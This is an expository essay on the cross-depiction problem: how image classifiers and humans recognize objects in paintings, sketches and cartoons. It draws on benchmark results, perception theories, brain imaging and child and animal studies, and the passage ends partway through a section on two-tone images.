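# Sketches, Paintings and Cartoons as Tests of Abstract Object Recognition

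## What is lost when an object is painted or drawn instead of photographed?

Object recognition is the task of naming the object that a picture shows. Someone who knows cats can recognize one in a photograph, an oil painting, a newspaper cartoon or a few pencil lines. Image classifiers, the computer programs that do this task, are mostly trained on photographs, and many fail to recognize drawings of objects that they easily recognize in photos. Computer vision researchers use the term "cross-depiction problem" for the problem of recognizing an object whether it is photographed, painted or drawn. A rendition is any depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph, such as a painting, cartoon, sketch, toy or sculpture.

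Test sets such as ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, PACS and DomainNet keep the object and change the style or medium. Researchers often treat accuracy on these sets as a measure of abstraction. How well it measures abstraction depends on what a rendition leaves out and which features the classifier relied on in photographs.

### How a classifier learns from photographs

A classifier takes the grid of coloured dots that makes up a picture and gives a score to each category on a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs a labelled picture through the network, compares the scores with the right answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the right category's score. It does this for a million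 or more pictures, many times over. Programmers don't supply a definition of a cat or specify which part of the picture to use.

Researchers test a model on pictures that were not used to train it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of those pictures for which the model gives the correct label the highest score.

The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the smaller competition set that people mean when they quote "ImageNet accuracy". This set has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so papers mostly report accuracy on the validation images. The classes are an odd mix that includes piers,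 barbershops and 120 breeds of dog.

ImageNet's makers queried image search engines in several languages and paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the object. The workers' instructions, quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), included "photos only, no painting, no drawings". A network trained on ImageNet therefore learns from very few renditions. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and found 410 renditions among the 31,448 images that hold objects of just one class. They also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a figure that includes the 3.8% of images with no object from any of the thousand classes.

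Any regularity that predicts the label helps a network during training, whether or not it has much to do with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on new pictures with the original layout, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

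An ordinary test set cannot reveal such a shortcut, because researchers usually make it by splitting one collection at random, which leaves the same patterns in the training and test images. In photographs, these patterns are often real facts about the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will get most cows right but fail on one photographed on a beach. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained networks only on the backgrounds of images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, and they reached roughly 40–50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. Surface texture may be another such shortcut, though *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes how heavily networks depend on it.

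### One cat, six pictures

Suppose a tabby cat sits on a sofa. Someone photographs it, and other people paint it, turn it into a cartoon character, trace its outline from the photo, sketch it freehand from memory, and draw it as a stick figure. The table describes a typical example of each picture, though individual artists' work will differ.

| Picture | Colour | Texture | Shading | Background | Contours | Proportions | Parts |
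|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | as in life | fur | from real light | sofa, room | exact | exact | all in view |
| Painting | close, or the painter's choice | brush marks | simplified | simplified or invented | slightly off | close | nearly all |
| Cartoon | flat, sometimes impossible | almost none | little | plain or absent | clean but restyled | exaggerated | fewer toes and whiskers |
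| Traced outline | none | none | none | none | exact to a line's width | exact | those with a visible edge |
| Free-hand sketch | none | none | none, or some hatching | none | wobbly, with gaps | wrong | those the drawer remembered |
| Stick figure | none | none | none | none | none | arbitrary | head, ears, body, legs, tail |

A painting of a cat keeps most of what a viewer could make out from across the room but loses the fine texture. The thousands of hairs in a photograph become a few hundred brushstrokes, which look much like the strokes on the sofa. A network that detects cats by their fur loses its best evidence, although a person might hardly notice the change.

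The cartoon adds a black line around the animal. A real cat has no such line, only a boundary where the cat ends and the sofa begins. A network trained on photographs has learned about edges between two differently coloured regions, but the cartoon's outline is a thin dark stripe with an edge on each side.

The tracing and the free-hand sketch are both black lines on white paper, so colour, texture and background cannot explain a difference in accuracy. They differ mainly in geometry. In the sketch, one ear may be twice the size of the other, a hind leg may join the body at the wrong place, and the back may stop short of the tail. A classifier that recognises the tracing but not the sketch has trouble with shape, and making it less sensitive to colour will not fix that.

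A line in the stick figure represents a whole leg, running down the middle of it, rather than marking the leg's boundary as a line in the tracing does. Even a perfect record of the cat's outline would therefore not match the stick figure anywhere. The stick figure also lacks the details that separate related classes, so no one could tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, or a tabby from a Siamese, when drawn this way.

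These pictures do not form a single scale from concrete to abstract. The cartoon has more colour than the tracing but much worse proportions. Three-dimensional renditions are even harder to place. A photograph of a plush cat on the same sofa shows real light and a real room, but the cat's fur is polyester and its head is as big as its body. Hendrycks and colleagues included such objects in ImageNet-R, which they gathered with search words such as "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "plush object". A score on such a mixed set averages over images that have lost very different kinds of visual information.

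### Three things that "abstract" can mean

People who say that a classifier recognizes objects "abstractly" may mean that its answers do not depend on surface appearance. Such a classifier would still answer "cat" if the cat were recoloured, its shading flattened and its fur removed. The traced outline tests this property almost in isolation, because it preserves the cat's geometry.

Abstract object recognition may instead mean recognising objects despite distorted shape, which both free-hand sketches and cartoons require. This ability is separate from ignoring surface appearance. A program that matched outlines against stored, exact cat contours would ignore colour but still fail on nearly every cat sketch drawn from memory.

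Abstract recognition may also mean understanding a depictive convention, a practice by which marks stand for things they do not closely resemble. Examples include a single line for a leg, curved strokes behind a cartoon tail to show that it is wagging, and crosses in place of a dead character's eyes. Naming the object is weak evidence for this kind of understanding, because a classifier could learn from examples that a circle with two triangles on top is a good cue for "cat" without representing the four strokes below as legs.

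A single accuracy figure combines the effects of all these changes. In a hypothetical test that is half paintings and half free-hand sketches, model A might name 90% of the paintings and 30% of the sketches, while model B names 60% of each. Both would score 60% overall, so the score doesn't show that model A handles changes of surface well and distorted shapes badly.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest summary of the loss is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on photographs minus accuracy on renditions of the same classes. If the classes differed, part of the gap could come from one set being harder than the other. Hendrycks and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on 200 ImageNet classes. It classified 92.1% of the photographs and 36.1% of the renditions correctly, a gap of 56 percentage points.

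The gap between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renditions can narrow even when a network gets worse at both. The same researchers tested a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which the training photographs carry small alterations designed to mislead the network. It scored 74.9% on photographs and 31.4% on renditions, a gap of only 43.5 points. Both scores were lower than the plain ResNet-50's, and the gap was narrower only because accuracy fell further on photographs than on renditions.

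Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern in current models. Every model they tested did worse on the 410 stray renditions in ImageNet than on single-label images as a whole. Accuracy dropped by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, and by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier. The researchers take the difference as a sign that learning from language helps with stylized pictures. It may well help, but GPT-5.4 still named fewer of the renditions correctly than EfficientNetV2 (75.6% against 79.0%), and its 2.3-point drop amounts to about nine of the 410 pictures.

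Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes accuracy on photographs into account. Their illustration has one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a changed one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model wins on the changed test by a single point, though it started ten points ahead. What they wanted to know was whether a model does better on the changed test than its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They called the surplus effective robustness:

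ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set (such as renditions), and β is a curve that gives the expected shifted accuracy for each standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtained β from models trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, with no special measures for robustness. They converted each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, then plotted the two converted accuracies against each other and fitted a straight line. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% is larger on the new scale than a step from 50% to 51%.

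In an invented example, three photograph-trained models score 60%, 80% and 90% on photographs, and 20%, 40% and 60% on renditions. These points form a curve when plotted as percentages, but a straight line on the logit scale, because each model's odds of being right on a rendition are one-sixth of its odds on a photograph. For instance, 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 40% means odds of 4 to 6. A fourth model scores 75% on photographs and 50% on renditions. Its odds on photographs are 3 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 3 to 6 on renditions, which is 33%. Its effective robustness is therefore 50 − 33 = 17 points. The model that scores 90% and 60% has an effective robustness of zero because it is on the line, even though it classifies more renditions correctly than the fourth model.

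The measure is reliable only if the trend line it is calculated from is reliable. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found that a trend among low-accuracy models may not carry over to high-accuracy ones when the training method or data differ. The cause of a high value is also unclear from the value alone. Taori and colleagues measured up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R for models with extra training data, but warned that this data may itself contain renditions.

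### Pretraining, fine-tuning and CLIP

That warning matters because many classifiers are now trained in two rounds. Pretraining on a large general collection sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them on a smaller set for the task at hand. One network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Instagram has plenty of drawings, which ImageNet's rules exclude.

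CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, dropped the fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns text into a list of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 image–text pairs and adjusts both networks so that the two lists become more similar when the image and text belong together and less similar when they don't.

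CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each category ("A photo of a cat.", "A photo of a dog."), the text network converts each sentence into numbers, and the program picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Across seven test sets with changed images, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP models reduced the average gap between accuracy on standard images and accuracy on changed ones by up to 75%.

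Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features, using the ImageNet training photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch. They could not say with confidence whether the gain came from patterns that hold only within ImageNet.

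## Why can a few lines stand for an object?

People can name a drawn cat immediately, even though a real cat has no line around it. Line drawings are more than 30,000 years old, but that is probably too recent for human eyes and brains to have evolved to interpret them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer graphics researchers have offered several explanations, each of which fits some drawings better than others.

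### Learned symbols or borrowed edges

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that pictures are a symbol system, like written language. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, takes this to imply that people learn the system entirely through culture. If so, someone who had never seen a picture should be no more able to recognize a drawn cat than to read the word "cat" in an unknown script. Sayim and Cavanagh (2011), in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*, reject any strong version of this view, because infants, people with little experience of pictures and even chimpanzees have recognized line drawings. They accept that some individual marks are conventions. The strokes that show a cartoon tail wagging are a likely example.

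The psychologist James Gibson doubted that bare outlines, "ghost shapes" with no surface inside them, could reveal much about how people see solid things. Comparing drawings with photographs cannot fully settle his doubt, because photographs are flat too.

Sayim and Cavanagh explain why a line can stand for an edge by pointing to nerve cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. Many of these cells respond to a boundary at a particular angle and ignore uniform areas. They evolved to find the edges of real things, where one side is lighter than the other, but they happen to respond just as well to a thin line. Lines drawn along the edges of a cube therefore set off much the same pattern of activity as the cube itself.

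That explanation is incomplete, because a program that marks every edge in a photograph often produces a poor drawing, as Sayim and Cavanagh themselves point out. A shadow across a face has a sharp border, which the program turns into a line. In the photograph, viewers can tell that it is a shadow because one side is darker. The line doesn't show this difference, so they take it for a fold or the end of a surface, and the face can look like meaningless marks. Artists leave shadow borders out. Sayim and Cavanagh infer that the brain must also distinguish the contours of objects from accidental ones, but they don't know where or how it does so.

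*The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (Hertzmann, 2021) adds that people see more than edges. A thin black outline and the rim of a solid black silhouette look quite different, but the edge explanation treats them as equivalent. That explanation also covers only one plain style. People still recognize objects shown in hatching, mosaic or even a pencil line gone over several times, although these produce edges that do not match those of the real scene.

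### A white object with a lamp at the viewer's eye

Hertzmann's alternative is that people see a line drawing as if it were a realistic picture, taken under unusual conditions. Suppose someone paints every object matte white and removes all light except one lamp at the viewer's eye. Surfaces that face the viewer are bright, and surfaces that curve away darken until they reach black at the rim. Hertzmann gives the brightness I of a point on the surface as:

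I = n · (c − p) / ‖c − p‖

Here p is the point, c is the position of the viewer and the lamp, and n is an arrow of length one at right angles to the surface. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between n and the direction to the viewer. Brightness is 1 where the surface faces the viewer directly, 0.5 where it tilts by 60 degrees, and 0 at the rim.

Lines drawn through the points where I = 0 trace the occluding contours, where a surface curves out of sight. Further lines can follow dark valleys, which are narrow strips with lighter surface on either side, such as the crease beside a nose. Graphics researchers call these lines suggestive contours. The result looks like a competent line drawing and is also a rough black-and-white copy of a realistic image. The lamp's position hides cast shadows and the white paint removes texture, which would explain why artists leave both out.

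On this hypothesis, any system that understands photographs, living or artificial, should also understand basic line drawings. Hertzmann tested one program that estimates distances in a scene and was trained only on photographs and film. It gave plausible results on some drawings, especially street scenes, but often did poorly. In his 2021 paper, he counts the test as a success, which is generous given how often the program did poorly. The failure of photograph-trained classifiers on drawings also seems to count against the hypothesis, unless those classifiers never inferred the shapes of objects.

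An ordinary drawing of a cube is harder to explain. Under the lamp, no dark line appears where two visible faces meet, yet people draw one there. Hertzmann suggests that viewers may learn to read such lines, or may see them as painted stripes or thin grooves. He also allows that reading very stylized drawings, including children's, may be a learned skill. The stick-figure cat belongs with these drawings, because a furry leg wouldn't look like a single line down its middle wherever the lamp was placed.

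### Where artists put their lines

In *Where Do People Draw Lines?*, Cole, Golovinskiy and colleagues tested how well geometry predicts which lines an artist will draw. They showed 29 people, mostly art students, computer images of bones, tablecloths, machine parts and invented shapes, and asked them to convey each shape with lines and no shading. Each person first drew freehand on blank paper, then redrew the same lines over a faint copy of the image, moving each one to where they had meant it to go. The redrawing let the researchers compare people's choices of lines without the inaccuracies of freehand drawing.

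Of the study's 208 drawings, the researchers kept the 170 that were traced carefully enough. The artists agreed closely. Across drawings of the same image, about 75% of the points in one drawing were less than a millimetre from the nearest line in another. Outer outlines and other occluding contours made up 57% of the lines.

To compare the artists' lines with computer-drawn ones, the researchers set each program so that 80% of what it drew lay within a millimetre of an artist's line. A standard edge detector covered 76% of the artists' lines. Three rules based on the object's three-dimensional shape together covered 81%, and adding the edge detector raised this to 86%. Some of the artists' remaining choices seem to depend on the whole object. Several artists said they had left out lines on a machine part because other lines already "implied" them.

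These figures come from favourable material. Cole and colleagues chose plain grey objects and avoided surface patterns, faces and common art-class subjects, so that participants would not draw from habit. The study therefore did not test how people draw markings such as a tabby's stripes.

Away from the occluding contours, sharp changes in brightness were the best single predictor of where artists drew lines. Hertzmann argues that this need not support the edge explanation, because where people draw lines need not reveal why lines work. An artist may add a line beside a nose because the nose would otherwise look flat, even if the white-object rendering has no dark valley there. Such a line falls where an edge is likely, but viewers could still read it as shading.

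### Naming drawings against the clock

Irving Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognize an object from a handful of simple solid parts, such as cylinders, cones and bricks, and from how those parts join. He counted 36 kinds of part and called them geons. He expected a few lines to be enough because lines can show every geon, while colour and texture give only secondary help. Exact measurements matter little, since the brain sorts parts into broad types, such as straight or curved.

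In work published in 1988, Biederman and Ginny Ju tested whether people recognize drawings more slowly than photographs. Participants saw slides of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds. Each object appeared both as a professional colour photograph and as a simplified drawing of its main parts. Biederman reports that people identified the drawings almost as fast as the photographs.

In a related experiment, he and other colleagues left parts out. They showed 48 people drawings of 36 objects for a tenth of a second each. For objects that needed six or nine parts to look complete, such as an aeroplane, people were almost 90% accurate when they saw only three or four. Which lines remained also mattered. When the researchers erased contour where viewers need it to separate the parts, the object became unidentifiable.

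Biederman doubted that stick figures work the same way. A giraffe made of pipe cleaners may be recognizable on a page of other labelled pipe-cleaner animals, but he thought a pipe-cleaner desk would not be. If he is right, people rely more on context to recognize a stick-figure cat than to recognize an outline.

Brodie, Wallace and Sharrat, in *Effect of Surface Characteristics and Style of Production*, found a larger role for surfaces. Lines are enough for quick recognition, but colour and texture can make it quicker. In their experiments, people named objects faster from black-and-white photographs than from line drawings, and fastest from colour photographs. Surface detail within drawings also sped up naming, even for objects that seemed recognizable from their parts alone. Photographs had no significant advantage in a verification task, though, so the size of the effect depends on the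 task.

### Drawings in the brain

Both the edge explanation and Hertzmann's hypothesis imply that a drawing and a photograph should produce similar brain activity. *Simple line drawings suffice for functional MRI decoding of natural scene categories* (Walther, Chai and colleagues, 2011) tested this with scenes. Ten people viewed pictures of six types of scene (beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices) while functional MRI (fMRI) tracked blood flow in their brains. Some runs showed colour photographs, and others showed drawings that trained artists had made by tracing those photographs. The researchers trained a program to identify the type of scene from the brain activity alone, then tested it on runs not used in training. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

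| Brain area | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, drawings | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (first stage of visual cortex) | 24% | 29% | 0.47 |
| V2 and VP (next stages) | 27% | 27% | 0.47 |
| V4 (intermediate stage) | 24% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Parahippocampal place area (prefers scenes) | 32% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Retrosplenial cortex (prefers scenes) | 23% | 23% | 0.76 |

No difference in accuracy between photographs and drawings was statistically significant, but with ten people and scores this close to guessing, a modest difference could easily have been missed. The last column, which is more informative, compares the program's mistakes on the two kinds of picture, such as taking a beach for a highway. In the two scene areas the mistakes were very similar, which suggests that drawings and photographs produced similar activity there. The evidence is weaker for early visual cortex,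 where the correlations in V1 and V2/VP fell just short of significance.

Walther and colleagues also removed lines from the drawings and briefly showed the altered drawings to 13 volunteers, who judged whether each matched the type of scene shown just before and after it. With three-quarters of the ink gone, the volunteers did worse when the long lines were missing than when the short ones were. Long lines tended to separate large regions, such as sea and sky, while short ones marked details such as leaves.

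In *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023) used colour photographs of 48 objects, each without a background. An artist copied each photograph twice, once as a detailed line drawing that kept most contours and once as a sketch that distorted the contours and the sizes of some parts. The researchers analysed fMRI scans from 23 people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 22, with 17 people in both groups. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track activity from one hundredth of a second to the next.

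For photographs, drawings and sketches alike, a program could tell which of two objects a person was looking at with better than chance accuracy. It could do this from activity in early visual cortex or in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later area that responds strongly to objects. In the MEG data, its accuracy peaked 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared for all three kinds of picture. Accuracy was highest for photographs and lowest for sketches. A program trained on one kind of picture also worked on the others, but less well. Singer and colleagues therefore call the brain's response tolerant of the type of depiction, rather than invariant to it.

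Singer and colleagues combined the two sets of recordings to estimate when information about the object reached each area, and found one difference in timing. In the LOC, the information peaked at about 150 milliseconds for all three kinds of picture, but it rose faster for photographs. They suspect this is because photographs have broad patches of light and dark that line drawings mostly lack, though they did not test this. They found no sign of an extra, slower stage of processing for drawings or sketches.

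The experiment had only one photograph, one drawing and one sketch of each object, so the program may have relied partly on simple visual differences between individual pictures. The researchers also showed participants every picture beforehand to make sure they could recognize it, so we still don't know how the brain copes with a puzzling sketch at first sight. The results also don't favour the edge explanation over Hertzmann's white-object explanation, since we would expect similar brain activity under either.

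### Why a free-hand sketch is harder than a tracing

Singer and colleagues also measured how much the pictures differed in simple visual features, using an early layer of a network trained on ImageNet. For each style, they measured how similar the network's responses to the 48 objects were, then compared these similarities between styles. The correlation was 0.79 between photographs and detailed drawings, but only 0.41 between photographs and sketches and 0.45 between drawings and sketches. By this measure, a sketch was almost as far from a detailed drawing as from a photograph, although sketches and drawings were both black lines on white. When people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, their answers hardly depended on the style, with a correlation of 0.97 between every pair of styles.

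Someone looking at a tracing mainly has to interpret lines as the boundaries of surfaces, and both the edge explanation and Hertzmann's hypothesis offer a reason why people can. With a free-hand sketch of a cat, that step can yield a misshapen animal with one huge ear and a badly attached leg, which the viewer still has to recognize as a cat. Biederman's broad types of part would explain why people can recognize the cat despite an overlong leg, but they would explain less if the leg grew out of the neck. Sayim and Cavanagh suggest that memory fills in missing details when the lines match a familiar prototype.

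The two tasks overlap because anyone who reads a sketch must also interpret its lines as boundaries. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* notes that tracings of a scene may reflect people's decisions about which lines to include, as well as what they see. The sketches in the brain study were only mildly distorted, since an artist made them while looking at a photograph. Drawings that untrained people make from memory can differ much more from the object's real shape.

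## Must people learn to recognize pictures?

If pictures were a code like writing, as Goodman argued, someone would have to teach every child to read them. Most children get this teaching, because their parents point at pictures in books and name them hundreds of times. Since an ordinary upbringing can't show whether these lessons matter, psychologists have instead studied infants, animals, people who grew up with few pictures, and one boy whose parents deliberately withheld the lessons.

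"Reading" a picture also covers several abilities. Someone looking at a comic strip may name a cat, see that the mouse it is chasing is farther away, know both are only ink on paper, and take the motion lines to mean the cat is running. A viewer can have one of these abilities without the others. Test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch measure only naming.

### A boy who learned words only from objects

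Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, followed a boy who learned his first words entirely from toys and other solid objects. His parents never named a picture for him or let him hear anyone else name one. Nearly all his toys were plain or coloured by part, as with a doll's hair and dress.

They couldn't keep all pictures out of his sight. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, and billboards lined the highways. Six times he came across a picture book or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food. One toy, a top, had elves on it, and his high chair had a decal of babies.

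At 19 months he began to look for pictures himself. He saw a horse on the television in the next room and shouted "dog", then pointed to the decal on his chair and said "baby". His parents could no longer ignore such remarks, so the testing began.

The researchers handed him 21 cards one at a time and recorded what he said. The cards were outline drawings and photographs of familiar things, such as a car, a shoe and keys. With one exception, they showed him the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so that he could not name the drawing by recalling a photograph he had already recognized.

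A toddler's words are hard to make out, and parents who know what is on the card may hear what they expect. Hochberg and Brooks therefore played the recordings to two judges who had not been in the room. The judges first listened to the boy naming real objects, to get used to his pronunciation, and then tried to tell from his words alone what each card showed. They chose from eight names, which could come in any order and any number of times. The boy did not name every picture correctly, but the researchers put the probability of a chance match well under 0.01, counting only the outline drawings that both judges identified correctly.

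For the next month the boy had plenty of picture books, but still nobody named the pictures for him. He then saw a second set of cards, which included two drawings of a wire cube he had played with that month. He surprised the researchers by calling the first drawing "box" at once, but he was unsure about the second.

Hochberg and Brooks conclude that people have an unlearned tendency to respond to lines on paper as they have learned to respond to the edges of surfaces. On this account, only the step from edges to lines is unlearned, since the boy had spent 19 months looking at solid things. One child with eight possible names can't show how well most children would do, or a child who had never seen a billboard. But people need to have a code explained to them, and nobody had told this boy that a particular outline meant "shoe". For simple drawings of familiar objects, that is strong evidence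 against Goodman's view.

### Infants recognize pictures before they understand them

Infants look less and less at something they see repeatedly, and look longer again when something new appears. Judy DeLoache, Mark Strauss and Jane Maynard used this habit in 1979 to test 5-month-olds. After the infants tired of a real object, they were less interested in a picture of it than in a picture of something new. They could also match line drawings of faces with photographs of faces.

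In *Picturing Objects in Infancy*, 31 nine-month-olds saw a photograph of an object and could then reach for the real object or a different one. They reached more for the different one, which suggests that they recognized the object from its photograph and preferred something new. The result was the same for colour and black-and-white photographs. A follow-up, *Developmental Trajectories of Picture Based Object Representation*, reports, however, that what infants learn from a picture seems weaker than what they learn from the object.

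At the same age, infants treat pictures in some ways like real objects. In *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, 9-month-olds in the United States and Ivory Coast felt the objects in pictures and tried to pick them up off the page, although infants that age can tell a picture from a real thing. *Do Both Pictures and Words Function as Symbols* (Allen and Carey, 2004) mentions a 16-month-old who tried to step into a picture of a shoe. This behaviour stops by about 19 months.

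A child can know that a picture is flat without knowing that it stands for something. Allen and Carey tested for this second kind of knowledge in 20 children, aged two on average, none of whom could name a whisk. They showed each child a small black-and-white line drawing of a whisk and repeated the word "whisk", usually five times. They then put the drawing next to a real whisk and asked the child to show them a whisk. A child who had only linked the word with the drawing itself should have chosen the drawing, or perhaps both. No child chose only the drawing, while 11 chose only the real whisk and nine chose both.

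The children might have liked real things better than cards. To check, the researchers taught another 20 children the word in the same way, then offered them the drawing and a strange tool for pushing waste down a sink. All 17 who answered chose the drawing. The results were similar at 18 months. These children did the reverse of the boy in 1962, learning the drawing first and then recognizing the object from it.

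Children can recognize pictures before they can use them as a source of information. In a study that Allen and Carey describe, an adult pointed to a spot in a photograph of a room to show where something was hidden. Children of 30 months could then find it in the real room, but 24-month-olds could not. Dillon and Spelke, in *Young Children's Use of Surface and Object Information in Drawings*, gave 144 four-year-olds line drawings of a furnished room, each with a dot marking a place. The children used either the walls and corners or the furniture to find the place, but didn't combine the two.

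Young children also consider what the artist meant to draw. In another study that Allen and Carey cite, three- and four-year-olds could later say what their own drawings showed, even when adults who had not watched them draw could not tell. The children could rely on memory as well as the marks. Much less is known about when children learn to read conventions such as motion lines. *Dialogic Book-Sharing as a Privileged Intersubjective Space* notes that infants can see purpose in moving abstract shapes, but that evidence is lacking for still images.

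### Chimpanzees, monkeys and chicks

Pigeons can recognize line drawings of objects from new angles after seeing only one view, though nobody explains pictures to them. Chimpanzees can recognize objects in line drawings too, according to a short survey in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024). Animals can also react to photographs without any experience of what they show. Martin-Malivel (2007) describes a 1966 experiment in which rhesus monkeys grew up alone and saw nothing but slides. They preferred slides of infant monkeys and reacted with fear to slides of threatening ones. These may have been inborn responses to certain faces and postures, though, in which case we could learn little from them about how animals recognize drawings of objects such as shoes.

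The evidence from chimpanzees is more mixed than the survey implies. Masayuki Tanaka used coloured sketches, cartoon-like clip art and black-and-white line drawings to test chimpanzees that had learned to sort colour photographs into categories. Close (2015) reports that two of the three juveniles could sort the line drawings without further training, but none of the adults could. *From colour photographs to black-and-white line drawings* (Close and Call, 2014) compared two adolescents with two adults and also found that the younger animals did better.

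The adults' failure is some evidence against Hertzmann's claim that anything able to understand photographs should also understand basic line drawings. But the study tested very few animals, and sorting is a demanding task. An adult chimpanzee might recognize the drawn flower but not apply the rule it had learned for photographs.

Wood and Wood asked whether an animal could learn to recognize an object if it had only ever seen line drawings. They used chicks, which become attached to whatever object they see in their first days and try to stay near it. Each chick hatched in the dark and spent its first week in a box with no solid objects, where a screen showed a single object turning back and forth. Eleven chicks saw the object with colour and shading, and another 12 saw it as an animated line drawing. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from old and new angles, and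 the other showed an unfamiliar object.

All 11 chicks in the shaded group reliably chose the familiar object. Even after more than 100 hours with the drawing, only four of the 12 chicks in the line-drawing group did better than chance, and the group as a whole did not. Two further experiments, one with an object that rotated a full 360 degrees and one with new flat shapes, had the same overall result. Wood and Wood conclude that object recognition requires experience with surfaces.

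"Requires" is a little strong, because in the first experiment, chicks that saw a line drawing of one of the two objects performed above chance as a group. The chicks were also never tested on going from a solid object to a drawing, as the boy was. Still, the results fit Hochberg and Brooks's account that lines help someone who already knows what the edges of solid objects look like.

Some evidence comes from people who gained sight late. Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) tested three people in India who had begun to see after being nearly blind from birth. They could pick out simple shapes that stood apart, but when outlines overlapped, they tended to take each enclosed region for a separate object. They did better when the shapes moved. Three people with imperfect eyesight provide only limited evidence, but their errors suggest that working out which lines belong together depends on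 practice at seeing.

### What improves between three and ten

Most pictures in these experiments were clear, and even preschool children do well with clear pictures. In *Getting the Picture*, children aged three to five had to match a real object to its picture. They were right 87% of the time with photographs, 81% with coloured drawings and 83% with schematic drawings, and the differences were not statistically significant.

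Children's own drawings are much harder to recognize. In *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2024) used a tablet in a children's museum to collect 37,770 drawings of 48 kinds of thing from 8,084 children aged two to ten. They then used some of the drawings in a game where a player saw one drawing and tried to tap the matching photograph from four of similar things, such as a dog, a bird, a fish and a rabbit. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

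The 1,789 players were aged three to ten. On drawings, three-year-olds did only slightly better than chance, and scores rose steadily with age. On photographs, every age group averaged between 90% and 93%, partly because the researchers dropped anyone who scored 75% or less on them. But the high photograph scores do mean that the remaining three-year-olds understood the game, and that their trouble was with the drawings.

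Long and colleagues also estimated how much information each drawing gave about its category by fitting a simple classifier to the responses of a network trained on ImageNet. Children of every age did better with more informative drawings, and older children gained more from the extra information. This held even among children who matched every photograph correctly. Drawings with more parts were generally easier to recognize, but those with very many parts were harder than those with a moderate number.

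Older children also drew more recognizable pictures, and better control of the pen explained only some of the improvement. Across 16 categories, the ones children drew more recognizably tended to be easier for other children to recognize, with a correlation of 0.53. Dogs and sheep were hard both to draw and to recognize, while rabbits and hats were easier.

A likely explanation is that children learn which features distinguish one category from another. A three-year-old may know that a wobbly closed line is an animal's body without knowing that long ears make it a rabbit rather than a dog. This learning has little to do with lines, since it also helps children recognize real animals. They rely on it more when a drawing is badly proportioned because the drawing has fewer other cues.

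### Black-and-white patches and a matching photograph

Two-tone images remain difficult to recognize for much longer. Researchers make them by blurring a greyscale photograph and turning every point black or white. The best-known example shows a Dalmatian sniffing at snowy ground. Many adults see only blotches at first, but once they have seen the original photograph, they can see the dog and find it hard to stop seeing it.

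Yoon, Winawer and colleagues, in *Striking Deficiency in Top-Down Perceptual Reorganization of Two-Tone Images in Preschool Children* (2007), found that this rarely happens in preschool children. They showed three- and four-year-olds seven two-tone images, each first alone and then beside the photograph it was made from. The children recognized 19% of the images alone. On another 40% of trials, they didn't see a match even with the photograph beside the image.

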